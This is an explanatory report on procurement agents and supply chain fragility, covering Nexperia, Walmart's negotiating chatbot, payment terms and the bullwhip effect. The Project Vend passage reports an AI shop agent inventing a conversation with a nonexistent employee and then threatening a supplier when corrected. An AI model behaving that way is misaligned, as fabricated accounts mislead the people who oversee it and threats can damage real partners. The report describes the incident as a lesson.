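# Cost-minimising procurement agents and supply chain fragility

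## What procurement agents decide, and what makes a supply chain fragile

Procurement is the work of buying what a company needs from other companies. A procurement agent is software that decides or negotiates the quantity, timing, supplier or price of purchases. Companies give the agent an objective, which is a quantity to minimise or maximise, usually some kind of cost. One concern is that agents that minimise cost will make supply chains more likely to fail. There is also a serious case that software will order more steadily than people, who have a poor record of doing so.

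### One cheap part

A carmaker that needs simple chips for brakes and electric windows has to decide how many to order and when. Nexperia, a Dutch company, sells these chips for fractions of a penny each. The lead time, which is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, might be eight weeks. The carmaker doesn't know exactly how many cars it will build in that time, so it keeps some safety stock, which is stock beyond expected demand. It also has to decide whom to buy from and on what terms. It can buy from Nexperia alone (single sourcing) or split the order with a rival (dual sourcing), which means testing and approving a second supplier. Software can take over either decision or both.

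In the autumn of 2025 this purchase went wrong for much of the car industry. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, and China retaliated by halting exports of the chips packaged at the company's Dongguan plant. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from there, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post found that one European carmaker did not normally prepare alternative supplies because it thought the chips were so cheap and plentiful. Honda estimated its losses at 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion), and an executive blamed reliance on a single supplier for some parts, according to Reuters' *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. Its finance chief told investors that the shortage had removed 110,000 vehicles from the North American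 forecast, WardsAuto reported. That is about two-fifths of the total cut to Honda's sales forecast in Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025), which also cites weak demand in Asia.

The Reuters investigation traces the damage to lean stocks and limited diversification. Human buyers arrived at both long before anyone offered them an agent.

### Four kinds of automation

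The oldest kind of procurement agent is a fixed reorder rule. Under an order-up-to rule, the software orders enough to bring its stock position up to a target level. The stock position is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus backlog (customer orders not yet filled). If the target is 100,000 chips and the company has 60,000 on hand, 25,000 on order and a backlog of 5,000, the software orders 20,000. The rule itself doesn't optimise anything. A planner picks the target, usually by weighing the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out.

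Optimisation software does that weighing itself. It uses forecasts, prices, freight rates and capacity limits to compute the cheapest workable plan, often for many parts and suppliers at once. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes such tools as widely used for planning and procurement. Some of them also address resilience, so the method isn't limited to cost.

In reinforcement learning, software learns an ordering rule instead of following one written by a person. It tries orders in a simulated supply chain, receives a score after each trial, and gradually shifts towards orders that score well. The result is a policy, a mapping from the current stock, backlog and goods in transit to the next order. The score is typically holding cost plus backlog cost, so lower is better. If *h* is the weekly cost of keeping one unit and *b* is the weekly penalty for owing one,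 each week costs *h* × stock + *b* × backlog.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A company instructs them in ordinary language, and they can read a supplier's offer, negotiate terms or place an order. *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) describes one such system, InvAgent, in which separate agents manage the stages of a supply chain and coordinate through written prompts. Freight platforms have used algorithms to price loads and recommend carriers for a decade, but Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) argue in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* that the shipper's agent is now starting to choose the carrier from the list. These kinds of agent overlap, since developers can train a language model further by reinforcement learning, and a language model can run optimisation software.

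### What the targets leave out

Unit price is the simplest target, but it leaves out the most. *Building Resilient Supply Chains* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2022) notes that a low quotation from a distant supplier can hide longer lead times, more exposure to disruption, and less access to ideas for innovation. Buyers often ignore these drawbacks because they are hard to express in money terms.

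Holding cost plus backlog cost is a better objective because it includes a penalty for running out. But it normally covers only one company's costs, leaving out what erratic orders cost the supplier and what a missed delivery costs firms further down the chain. Training on ordinary demand also exposes a policy to few long interruptions, or none. And a constant penalty per missing unit is a poor fit when one missing chip can hold up a whole car.

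Finance departments often aim to reduce working capital, the money a company has tied up in its day-to-day operations, which includes stock. Bosch, the German parts maker, for example, was buying about €200 million of Nexperia products a year, according to The Jerusalem Post. Three months' extra stock would tie up about €50 million and, at an assumed holding cost of 10% a year, cost about €5 million annually. A working-capital target counts the whole €50 million as a loss and leaves out the weeks of production the stock might save. It is hard to say whether the stock would be worth buying, because nobody knew in advance that this part would be the one to run short, and a company would have to hold the same cover for a great many cheap parts.

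In the first three kinds of automation, anything absent from the formula and its constraints has no weight. With a language model, the company cannot tell from the instruction how much weight a factor has. An agent told only to "minimise cost" may still keep a second supplier, because its training included plenty of advice about doing so, or it may not.

### Fragility and high cost are different complaints

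A supply chain is fragile if a small or local shock causes a large loss of output. A carmaker that keeps six months of chips in a warehouse and has three approved suppliers pays for both even in years without a disruption, but loses little when a plant closes. A competitor that has cut both will have lower average costs, perhaps for a decade, but its supply chain is more fragile.

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) defines fragility formally. In its model, each firm needs several custom-made inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Every supply relationship works with some probability, and a firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce. The network's reliability is the share of firms able to produce. The network is fragile if any reduction in that probability, however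 small, brings reliability close to zero once the supply chains are long enough. The networks in the model withstand isolated failures quite well but can still collapse when every relationship becomes slightly less likely to work, for instance because credit tightens. A test that removes one supplier at a time can therefore miss the risk from a small, widespread decline.

Local failures do their damage through cascades. When one firm stops production, the firms that depend on it, directly or through intermediaries, stop too. Cascades also happen between the plants of one company. Elliott and colleagues cite two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998, after which 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants shut down. The strikes reduced the company's earnings by $2.83 billion.

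### Three routes to fragility

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order variability from the final customer back towards the first supplier. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) made Procter & Gamble's Pampers nappies the standard example. Babies use nappies at a very steady rate, but when the company examined orders for Pampers, it found that shop sales varied a little, distributors' orders varied more, and its own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied most.

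Even a sensible ordering rule can make orders vary more than sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs a week and uses an order-up-to rule with a target of four weeks' sales. One week it sells 110. If it treats this as the new normal, its target rises from 400 to 440, so it orders 110 packs to replace what it sold and another 40 to reach the new target. A 10% rise in sales has produced a 50% rise in the order. The wholesaler sees only the order, and may react in the same way. Longer lead times make the jump bigger because the shop has to cover more weeks. Besides forecasting, Lee and colleagues name three other causes: batching of orders, price promotions that lead customers to stock up, and inflated orders during shortages (shortage gaming).

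Shortage gaming, which means ordering more than needed in expectation of rationing, is the cause most likely to turn a tight market into a failure. If a supplier short of stock fills half of each order, a buyer who needs 1,000 units benefits from ordering 2,000. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged and the company could not tell how much of the demand was real. Many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended, and the surplus stock and capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars. Conditions that encourage shortage gaming still arise. In November 2026 Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" as chipmakers shifted capacity towards AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

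**Supplier concentration** is the degree to which purchases of an item fall on few suppliers. A buyer can reduce its own exposure by dual sourcing, but concentration also builds up across buyers, and further up the chain where they cannot see it. In 2008 Ford's chief executive asked the US government to rescue his competitors, because 90% of Ford's suppliers also served other carmakers and might have failed with them. Replacing a supplier is slow even for simple parts. One person in the industry told Reuters that testing and approving substitutes for Nexperia's chips could take up to a year.

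Concentration can also help a supply chain recover from a disruption. In 1997 a fire stopped production at Aisin Seiki, the only maker of a valve that went into every Toyota. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, more than 200 firms set up alternative production, and Toyota's assembly plants reopened after two days. Long relationships with a small group of suppliers made that possible, and an agent that switches suppliers whenever it can save a fraction of a penny would not build them.

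**Low stock.** Just-in-time supply means delivering goods as the buyer needs them, with little stock in between. American companies have held less and less stock relative to sales over the past three decades. The Council holds that low stock alone does not make a supply chain fragile. This seems right, because how much stock a company needs depends on how long replacements take to arrive. Toyota originally combined low stock with nearby production and a workforce able to solve problems quickly. Many American firms copied the low stock but used supply lines four to six weeks long. When Toyota learned that its chip suppliers needed four months to make an order, it kept four months of chips.

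### The comparison with a human buyer

All three routes existed when people did the buying, and people had much the same targets. The Council says companies reward many purchasing staff "exclusively for driving down quoted prices". It is therefore fair to compare an agent with a human buyer who has the same target and very likely already uses planning software. The agent adds fragility only if it pursues the target harder than that buyer, acts faster, makes different mistakes, or is more similar to other buyers' agents than human buyers are to each other.

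A purchasing manager told to cut prices may still keep a second supplier out of habit or because of what happened last time. Theory suggests that an agent is less likely to do this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine that optimises an objective covering only some of the things its owner values, in a world where resources are limited. If the machine settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine could otherwise trade some of it for more of something the objective includes. In their worked example, the owner does better at first and worse only as optimisation continues, so mild cost-cutting can help a company even if relentless cost-cutting harms it. The result assumes that the machine never stops optimising early, which may not be true of real agents. The lowest possible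 level also depends on the limits people set, so a company can raise the minimum by forbidding its agent to go below eight weeks of stock.

Faster ordering could either reduce or increase swings in orders. When Lee and colleagues wrote, companies often ran their planning systems once a month, and Procter & Gamble estimated that each customer invoice cost it between $35 and $75. Buyers therefore placed large, infrequent orders, which made the swings larger. An agent that can order daily at almost no cost removes that reason for batching. But it could also respond to a rumour of shortage within minutes, and if the supplier's other customers have agents too, a rush of inflated orders could arrive before anybody has checked the rumour.

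Similarity among agents matters because a supplier can cope with one buyer's mistake more easily than with the same mistake from all its buyers. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so their choices and errors coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when no unusual shock occurs and the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one user than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects to condemning monoculture by a quick analogy with farming, though its analysis favours variety where the single algorithm is only as good as its rivals. In the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models sent 34 to 38 of 50 first-day requests to the same one of twenty carriers,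 and agents built on two other companies' models also favoured that carrier. Demand then spread out because prices rose and trucks filled up. Human buyers are not independent of one another either, as Ford's shared suppliers show, so the agents' similarity has to be compared with theirs.

People in ordering experiments tend to forget about goods that are already on their way, and so order them twice. Language models make different errors. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had them run the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. Two of the models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Total costs also varied widely between identical runs for many of the earlier models, so a supplier could not rely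 on such an agent to place the same order in the same circumstances. The best configuration of agents nevertheless ran the chain at up to 80% lower average cost than teams of students.

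## Automated buying as companies use it

Companies have tended to use their newest agents to bargain over price and terms, while older planning software sets order quantities, the only decision students make in the Beer Game. The best-documented case is Walmart, which has used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers since 2021.

### Walmart's negotiating software

A company of Walmart's size has thousands of suppliers whose contracts are too small to be worth a buyer's time. Pactum designed its negotiating chatbot for these suppliers. Kahn (2021) describes how it works in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. The customer first tells Pactum what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which trade-offs it would accept, and what limits the chatbot must not cross. The chatbot then asks the supplier questions that reveal its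 preferences, and looks for the deal worth most to the customer while trying to leave the supplier reasonably content. A person handles anything outside the limits, according to Pactum's *The Procurement Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026).

This objective is broader than unit price, since a customer can tell the software that it also cares about delivery times. But the customer decides what counts, and Pactum has its own financial reasons to favour quick gains. Under one contract it offered in 2021, it took a quarter of the customer's first-year gains, less the licence fee, so a supplier's trouble in the third year would not have reduced the payment.

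Walmart's Canadian business tested an AI chatbot for supplier negotiations in a three-month pilot with 89 suppliers and five buyers, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations*. The suppliers provided things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated.

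Walmart also got more time to pay suppliers, but sources disagree on how much. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that the payment period was extended *to* an average of 35 days, while ProcureCon Supply Chain reports that it was extended *by* 35 days. They also disagree on whether the 64% refers to the suppliers that took part or to the 100 that Walmart invited, so the number of agreements is either 57 or 64.

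Before the pilot, Walmart's buyers had mostly not negotiated with suppliers this small. The 1.5% is therefore relative to no negotiation, and doesn't show whether the software bargains harder than a person would.

Walmart later took the chatbot to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and extended it to transport rates, some goods for resale and some mid-sized suppliers. The agreement rate rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that by 2025 Walmart was letting the software finalise replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval.

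Nearly all of these numbers come from Walmart or Pactum. ProcureCon Supply Chain took the pilot results from a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by Walmart executives. The 68% came from Darren Carithers, a Walmart vice-president, in a Bloomberg interview quoted by Gizmodo. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes to Pactum the claim that the chatbot can hold 2,000 negotiations at once. The reported share of suppliers who prefer the chatbot to a human ranges from about 75% in Bloomberg's reporting to 82% in Pactum's marketing. The figures may still be right, since they roughly agree with one another and a 3% saving on neglected contracts is plausible. But the companies chose what to count, and no outsider seems to have audited the results.

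### Later payment and small suppliers

The longer payment period deserves more attention than the saving, because it can make the supply chain more fragile, yet an ordinary procurement report would record it as a success. A supplier pays for wages and materials before it delivers, then waits for its money. If the buyer takes longer to pay, the supplier has to finance those costs for longer.

Suppose a small firm sells Walmart $1.2 million of shopping carts a year. If Walmart pays 35 days later than before, the firm has about $115,000 more in unpaid invoices at any moment. If it borrows at 12%, that costs nearly $14,000 a year, on top of the $18,000 it lost through a 1.5% price cut. Walmart, if it can borrow at 4%, gains less than $5,000 from the delay, so the two companies together are about $9,000 a year worse off. (If the payment period instead rose from 20 days to 35, the extra invoices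 come to about $49,000 and the firm's cost to about $6,000. This is why it matters which account of the pilot is right.)

The interest is probably the smaller problem, because a firm that has already used up its credit has less room to survive a lost order or another late payer. *Modelling viable supply networks with cooperative adaptive financing* (Proselkov, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) reviews research showing that powerful buyers who delay payment can restrict a supplier's capacity over time, and that the shortage of cash often spreads to the supplier's own suppliers. Small and medium-sized firms are the most exposed. In the paper's simulation, payment delays depend on the relative power of buyer and seller, and banks lend small firms at most twice their previous cash position and large firms at most four times theirs. A firm drops out of the network when it has run out of cash and expects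 to receive less than it owes over the next 120 days. Its trading partners then lose a customer or a supplier. The simulated networks last longer when firms base their cash reserves partly on what nearby firms are doing. But the researchers assumed the payment delays rather than taking them from contracts negotiated by software.

Barrot (2016), in *Trade Credit and Industry Dynamics*, studied a French reform that limited how long customers could take to pay trucking firms. The firms' probability of default fell by about a quarter, and the effect was concentrated among those short of cash. This makes it hard to dismiss the risk that procurement agents could endanger suppliers by paying them later. But the contracts were between people and the reform shortened the wait, so the result can't simply be reversed to predict the effect of an agent that lengthens it.

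Companies have always squeezed small suppliers, but an agent lets them squeeze more suppliers, more quickly. Pactum advertises that a single campaign can move every supplier to the customer's chosen payment period at once. A human team would take months or years to work through the list, and might notice if the first few dozen suppliers began to struggle. According to its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, Pactum also has more than 50 large customers, so a supplier that sells to several of them could receive similar requests in the same quarter.

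An agent can also arrange for suppliers to be paid earlier in return for a discount. Pactum's software signs suppliers up to early-payment schemes, and Walmart offers its own through a service called C2FO. In a Pactum case study, *A Fortune 50 retailer achieves 1.5% savings through early payment discounts*, the standard payment period stayed the same and suppliers gave up 1.5% to be paid early. If the money arrives 30 days sooner, 1.5% works out at about 18% a year, which is expensive credit, though a firm that cannot get a bank loan may still want it. Suppliers can refuse, and around a third did in Walmart's programme. The negotiations also cover termination rights and future business, so a supplier may accept later payment in return for a more secure contract.

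Nobody appears to have measured the net effect. No published study has tracked whether suppliers that accepted longer payment terms from Pactum's software then borrowed more, cut stock or failed.

### How much authority companies give

Revilla and Saenz distinguish software that only assists a buyer, software that can adjust a contract within set limits while people make the critical decisions, and software that completes the whole negotiation. All three types are in use. A multinational utility has a system that drafts contract renewals but never sends them. At Maersk, the Danish shipping group, the software got better prices the more rounds it negotiated with a supplier, and a human expert approved the final agreement. Walmart's replenishment negotiations need no such approval. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) listed Maersk and Vodafone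 alongside Walmart as companies that run AI negotiators at scale with binding terms, although a person may still sign a deal with binding terms at the end.

The industrial group Honeywell is Pactum's main example for 2026. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations covering over $500 million of spending, an average of roughly $200,000 each. One of them saved $65,000 without any buyer taking part. Pactum also says Honeywell "improved payment terms by 10%", which presumably means that suppliers now wait longer to be paid. The software also handles much larger contracts. Procurement Magazine (2025) puts its largest single deal at $140.5 million and its fastest at 87 seconds.

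Such companies are unusual. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) comes closest to measuring how many firms let agents commit money. It reports a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None of the companies fully allowed AI to act on its own. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted agents to looking up information. Only 5% of retailers let an agent execute anything, and then only with human approval. That 5% is one retailer if the 60 companies were split evenly among the three industries.

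Walmart's practice shows that the figure for the whole economy can't be zero, and a sample of 60 could easily miss the few exceptions. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports a larger survey of 240 procurement leaders, sponsored by the software vendor Zycus, in which 6% already used agents to negotiate purchases and 82% were open to it. An agent can negotiate without being allowed to commit money, so the 6% is probably an upper limit on what PYMNTS was asking about. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology buyers and executives and found that a clear majority of their companies kept a human in control.

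Far more companies are willing to let AI agents buy for them than currently do so. In a survey of 300 American procurement and supply chain leaders, Levelpath's *AI Tops Enterprise Buying Priorities Yet Takes the Longest to Buy* found that 20% would let an agent complete purchases under $10,000, another 14% purchases under $1,000, and 6% anything within an approved budget. Levelpath sells procurement agents, and all its respondents were already buying AI software, so they may be keener than most. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 18% of 213 procurement executives surveyed by the research firm Gartner had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve.

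These surveys ask about AI, and their respondents probably did not count the older software that sends out reorders every night, which is a large omission. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Amazon had moved demand forecasting, stock ordering and some price negotiation from its retail staff to software, under a programme known internally as "hands off the wheel". A retailer with millions of products can hardly operate any other way. So the share of companies that let a language model spend money may be close to zero, while older software already places a great many of the world's routine orders without anyone approving them.

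### When automated buying went wrong

The older systems have a longer record, which includes some well-known failures. In June 2000 Nike began using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies, which turned sales forecasts into orders for its contract factories. The software ordered thousands too many Air Garnett shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans. Nike estimated the lost sales at about $100 million, and its share price fell by about a fifth when it announced the problem in February 2001. Christopher Koch described the failure in *CIO* magazine in 2004. The $400 million that people often quote as the price of the software was the budget for Nike's whole supply chain overhaul.

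The software produced the wrong quantities, but Nike's managers had decided to switch it on before the rest of the new system was ready, connect it to old databases it didn't fit, and let its output reach the factories without enough checking. Shoes take months to make, so wrongly ordered pairs kept arriving after Nike had found the fault. The factories had to make the wrong shoes and then rush the right ones, and shops went without Jordans. The $100 million covers only Nike's loss, and there is no comparable figure for anyone else's.

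In March 2019 many of Amazon's wholesale suppliers stopped receiving their regular purchase orders without warning. Bloomberg reported that the halt affected thousands of them, and that Amazon was encouraging vendors to sell directly to shoppers through its marketplace, where the vendor, not Amazon, pays for the stock. Within days Amazon resumed many of the orders and gave suppliers 60 days to join a brand verification programme. The reporting suggests that people chose this policy, although the halt is sometimes blamed on a runaway algorithm. Amazon normally used software to set how much it bought from each vendor, and the new policy overrode the software for all of them at once.

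Here the harm reached other firms. Some vendors had stock they had bought or made for Amazon and nowhere else to send it, though no one has published a count of how many failed. Automation mattered mainly because it left vendors with few people at Amazon to call. A buyer who has to telephone two hundred suppliers to cancel their orders will hear objections from the first ten.

Neither case involved a language model, but *Project Vend* (2025) did. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work and, without telling Claude, also acted as the wholesaler.

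The shop lost money, and its net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The worst loss came from metal cubes, which Claude bought in a batch after one employee asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, and then sold below cost. Claude had mistaken a joke among a few customers for demand and bought too much, whereas a critic of cost-cutting agents would expect it to hold too little stock. This kind of overreaction starts a bullwhip effect. Claude also invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claude threatened to find another restocking service, but nothing came of the threat. At a company with real suppliers, an agent that could act on such a mistake might have ended a good relationship with one because of a conversation that never happened.

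People decided what Claude could buy and how much money it had, and no other firm suffered. The first phase used a model from early 2025. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Simulated supply chains run by language models allow many more trials than one office shop, but they have no real customers.

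### Faster response to disruptions

Advocates of these systems argue that speed will make supply chains sturdier. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, describe agents that notice a disruption, check stock, recalculate production schedules, find other sources and start buying from them. They write that this cycle, which once took days, can now take minutes. Metzger works for SAP, which sells such software. Gartner (2026) forecasts that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031, but advises them for now to leave only low-risk decisions entirely to software.

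The argument is plausible, since a company that learns on Monday that a plant has closed can do more than one that learns on Friday. But the published evidence is thin, and much of it consists of scenarios. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) describes a ship that detects a danger in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around Africa, reallocates stock and renegotiates delivery dates within minutes, but it names no shipping line that has done this. Walmart did cut its negotiations from several weeks to 11 days, but these were routine contract talks, not responses to a crisis. The most concrete example is in Revilla and Saenz. IDEXX Laboratories used AI to work out which of its more than 70 global suppliers were vulnerable to sanctions on Russia, and could then adjust contracts before trouble arrived. Detecting the risk was useful, but the example includes no figure for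 the disruption avoided.

How much speed helps depends on what is delaying the recovery. In the Nexperia shortage the slow step was approving substitute chips, so saving three days on the decision would have changed little. Speed helps far more when approved substitutes exist but are scarce, because the first buyer gets them. But one company's gain is then largely another's loss, and if every buyer has a fast agent, the supply chain may be no better supplied than before. Gieger and Metzger concede something close to this when they warn that companies with similar data and optimisation logic could all turn to the same suppliers, transport or stock.

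### What companies leave unmeasured

Nearly all the published results cover savings, agreement rates, payment terms, days per negotiation and supplier satisfaction. Surveys of users also cover hours saved and the volume and quality of work. The Hackett Group, a consultancy, found that early gains were mainly in cycle time, productivity and effectiveness, and that only 12% of procurement organisations had deployed AI on a large scale. Cutting costs may not be what the software does best, since the 213 executives Gartner surveyed reported less value from AI in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas.

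None of these results shows how many suppliers failed after an agent changed their terms, what share of purchases went to the largest suppliers before and after, or how much orders varied. BCG came closest by asking whether agents had reduced exposure to risk, improved supplier quality or opened access to new suppliers. It grouped these benefits with better negotiating results as "external value". Respondents reported high external value less often than internal gains such as productivity, but these are opinions, and we can't tell from the grouped results which benefit was missing.

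Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* reports an average saving of 11% where suppliers compete for an order and 5.2% where there is only one. The purchases may differ in other ways, but if competition explains the gap, a cost-minimising company has a reason to keep at least one rival in the bidding. But it has no similar reason to give the rival any of the order, and a supplier that keeps losing will eventually stop bidding, which can increase supplier concentration.

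Companies could fill part of the gap with little extra work. Pactum's *Capture savings* suggests that a customer start with a pilot of around 150 negotiations. For a while, the customer has some suppliers on new terms and many similar ones on old terms. If it picked the 150 at random, it would only have to count how many suppliers in each group were still delivering on time a year or two later.

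## The theory of order swings

In the absence of figures from these companies, theory gives some idea of how automated buying might affect order swings, but theorists disagree about what causes them. John Sterman's 1989 study of the Beer Game attributed the swings to players' mistakes, especially their habit of ignoring goods already on order. If he was right, software that keeps an accurate count should prevent much of the problem. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) agrees that such mistakes play a part. But it proves that even when buyers make none, their orders can vary more than their sales because they are minimising their own costs, and replacing them with software would not remove that cause.

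The supplier bears much of the cost through overtime, idle capacity and rushed freight. Lee and colleagues quote trade estimates that put the excess costs at 12.5% to 25%.

### When orders simply follow demand

Suppose a shop knows that it sells 100 packs a week on average, and that one week's sales don't help predict the next week's. Its supplier always delivers in full after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The cheapest policy is then an order-up-to rule with a fixed target, high enough to cover average sales until the next delivery plus some safety stock.

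If the shop sells 180 packs, its stock position falls 180 below the target, so it orders 180. The supplier therefore sees exactly what customers bought, one week late. Amplification is usually measured as the variance of orders (their average squared distance from the mean) divided by the variance of demand. Here the ratio is 1, so minimising cost does not by itself amplify swings in demand.

Lee and colleagues derive their four causes by dropping these assumptions one at a time. A shop that doesn't know its future demand has to forecast it from past sales. Buyers have a reason to inflate their orders when a supplier may run short, to combine orders when each one carries a fixed cost, and to buy early when prices vary.

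### Learning from recent sales

In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues analyse the case where the shop has to estimate its average sales. Each week it calculates its mean weekly sales over the last *p* weeks and sets its target at *L* times that mean, where *L* is the lead time, including the week until the next order. The shop now orders the amount it sold, plus any rise in the target or minus any fall.

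If *L* = 4 and *p* = 8, a single unusual week changes orders twice. Sales have been 100 packs a week for months, and then in one week they are 180. The eight-week mean rises from 100 to 110, so the target rises from 400 to 440, and the shop orders 180 + 40 = 220. Sales go back to 100, and so do orders. Eight weeks later the unusual week drops out of the mean, the target falls by 40, and the shop orders only 60. Customers bought 80 extra packs in one week, but the supplier received one order 120 above the usual 100 and a later one 40 below it.

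In general the order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times last week's sales, minus *L*/*p* times the sales of the week that has just dropped out of the mean. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the order is the sum of the squares of those two multipliers, times the variance of sales:

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

In the example, that is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The formula is a lower bound because many buyers also re-estimate their safety stock from recent forecast errors, which can add further variation. It is exact for a buyer that holds a fixed number of weeks of average sales, as did a large American retailer that Chen and colleagues had worked with. The derivation lets the shop return surplus stock free of charge whenever the calculated order is negative. This is unrealistic, but it made little difference in Chen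 and colleagues' simulations.

The formula depends only on the ratio of lead time to the length of the demand history, so a buyer with twice the lead time can keep its orders as steady by using twice the history. Without the extra history, a longer lead time makes orders swing more. If a chip foundry needs twelve weeks and the buyer orders weekly, *L* is 13, and with eight weeks of data the variance of orders is about 9.5 times the variance of demand.

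One could object that this is not cost minimisation. The shop's true average never changed, and if the shop had known that, it would have left the target alone. It overreacted because eight weeks of sales are not enough to tell a lucky week from a lasting change, and a cleverer agent might do better.

Lee and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the shop knows exactly how demand behaves. Suppose half of any departure from average sales carries over into the next week. After a good week the shop is right to expect more good weeks, and the cheapest policy is to raise the target. With a delivery delay of three weeks, the shop orders about 19 extra packs under their formula when sales rise by 10, and its orders have 2.8 times the variance of its sales. Even with no delivery delay the ratio is 1.75. The shop minimises cost, makes no mistakes and already has the best possible forecast, so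 no forecasting agent could improve on it.

The same reasoning can produce steadier orders. Some customers stock up one week and skip the next, so a good week predicts a bad one. If each departure from average sales is followed, on average, by one half as large in the opposite direction, a buyer who understands this and faces no delivery delay will place orders with only a quarter of the variance of its sales. *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process* (2010) gives the general condition, which depends on what a surprise in sales implies for the rest of the lead time, because the buyer has to order now for all of those weeks. If the surprise raises expected sales in every week, all the extra demand goes into a single order, but if the later effects cancel the first, the order shrinks. This may partly explain why, as *Information Transmission and the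 Bullwhip Effect* reports, only about two-thirds of American public companies amplify swings in demand.

### Whether agents would forecast more steadily

Procurement agents can base orders on years of sales data, which should make orders steadier. But companies may buy agents for their responsiveness and let them react to only the last few days of sales, which could make orders swing more.

Suppose the shop hands its ordering to an agent that orders daily. With a three-week delivery time, *L* is 22 days. If the agent still averages eight weeks of sales, the ratio of daily order variance to daily sales variance is about 2.1, slightly lower than the 2.5 for weekly ordering. If it averages only the last eight days, the ratio is about 22. In this model, nearly all of the increase comes from averaging fewer days of sales, and ordering more often does no harm.

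A company that chooses a forecasting method on accuracy alone may not notice how the method affects the variability of its orders. Chen and colleagues compare the moving average with exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent sales and progressively less to older ones. When the two methods are set to have equally large forecast errors, the numbers used above give a ratio of 2.5 for the moving average and about 3.7 for exponential smoothing. Looking for trends also makes orders more variable, whether or not a trend exists, because the buyer must then re-estimate a second number every week.

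Agents can also re-estimate the lead time, which most textbook models treat as known. Michna and Nielsen (2013), in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, show that forecasting lead times from recent deliveries adds two more amplifying terms to the variance ratio. If the shop sells 100 packs a week and one late shipment raises its estimate of the lead time by a week, its target rises by 100 packs and it orders an extra week's supply, even though customers are buying no more than before. If several buyers do this at once, the extra orders could lengthen the supplier's queue and seem to confirm the new estimate.

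### Four stages in a row

The supplier usually has its own supplier, and forecasts in the same way from the orders it receives. Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each have *L* = 4 and *p* = 8. The table shows how the one-week surprise of 80 packs moves up the chain, first when each stage sees only the orders from the stage below, and then when all four see customer sales.

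| Stage | Extra packs ordered, each stage forecasting from orders received | Extra packs ordered, all stages seeing customer sales |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 120 | 120 |
| Wholesaler | 180 | 160 |
| Distributor | 270 | 200 |
| Factory | 405 | 240 |

In the first case, every stage treats the inflated order from the stage below as demand and enlarges it by half. The variance ratios multiply, so the lower bound after four stages is 2.5⁴, or about 39. If all four stages use the same eight-week window, the exact figure is higher, about 83, because each stage's later cutback reaches the next stage just as that stage drops the original surprise from its own mean.

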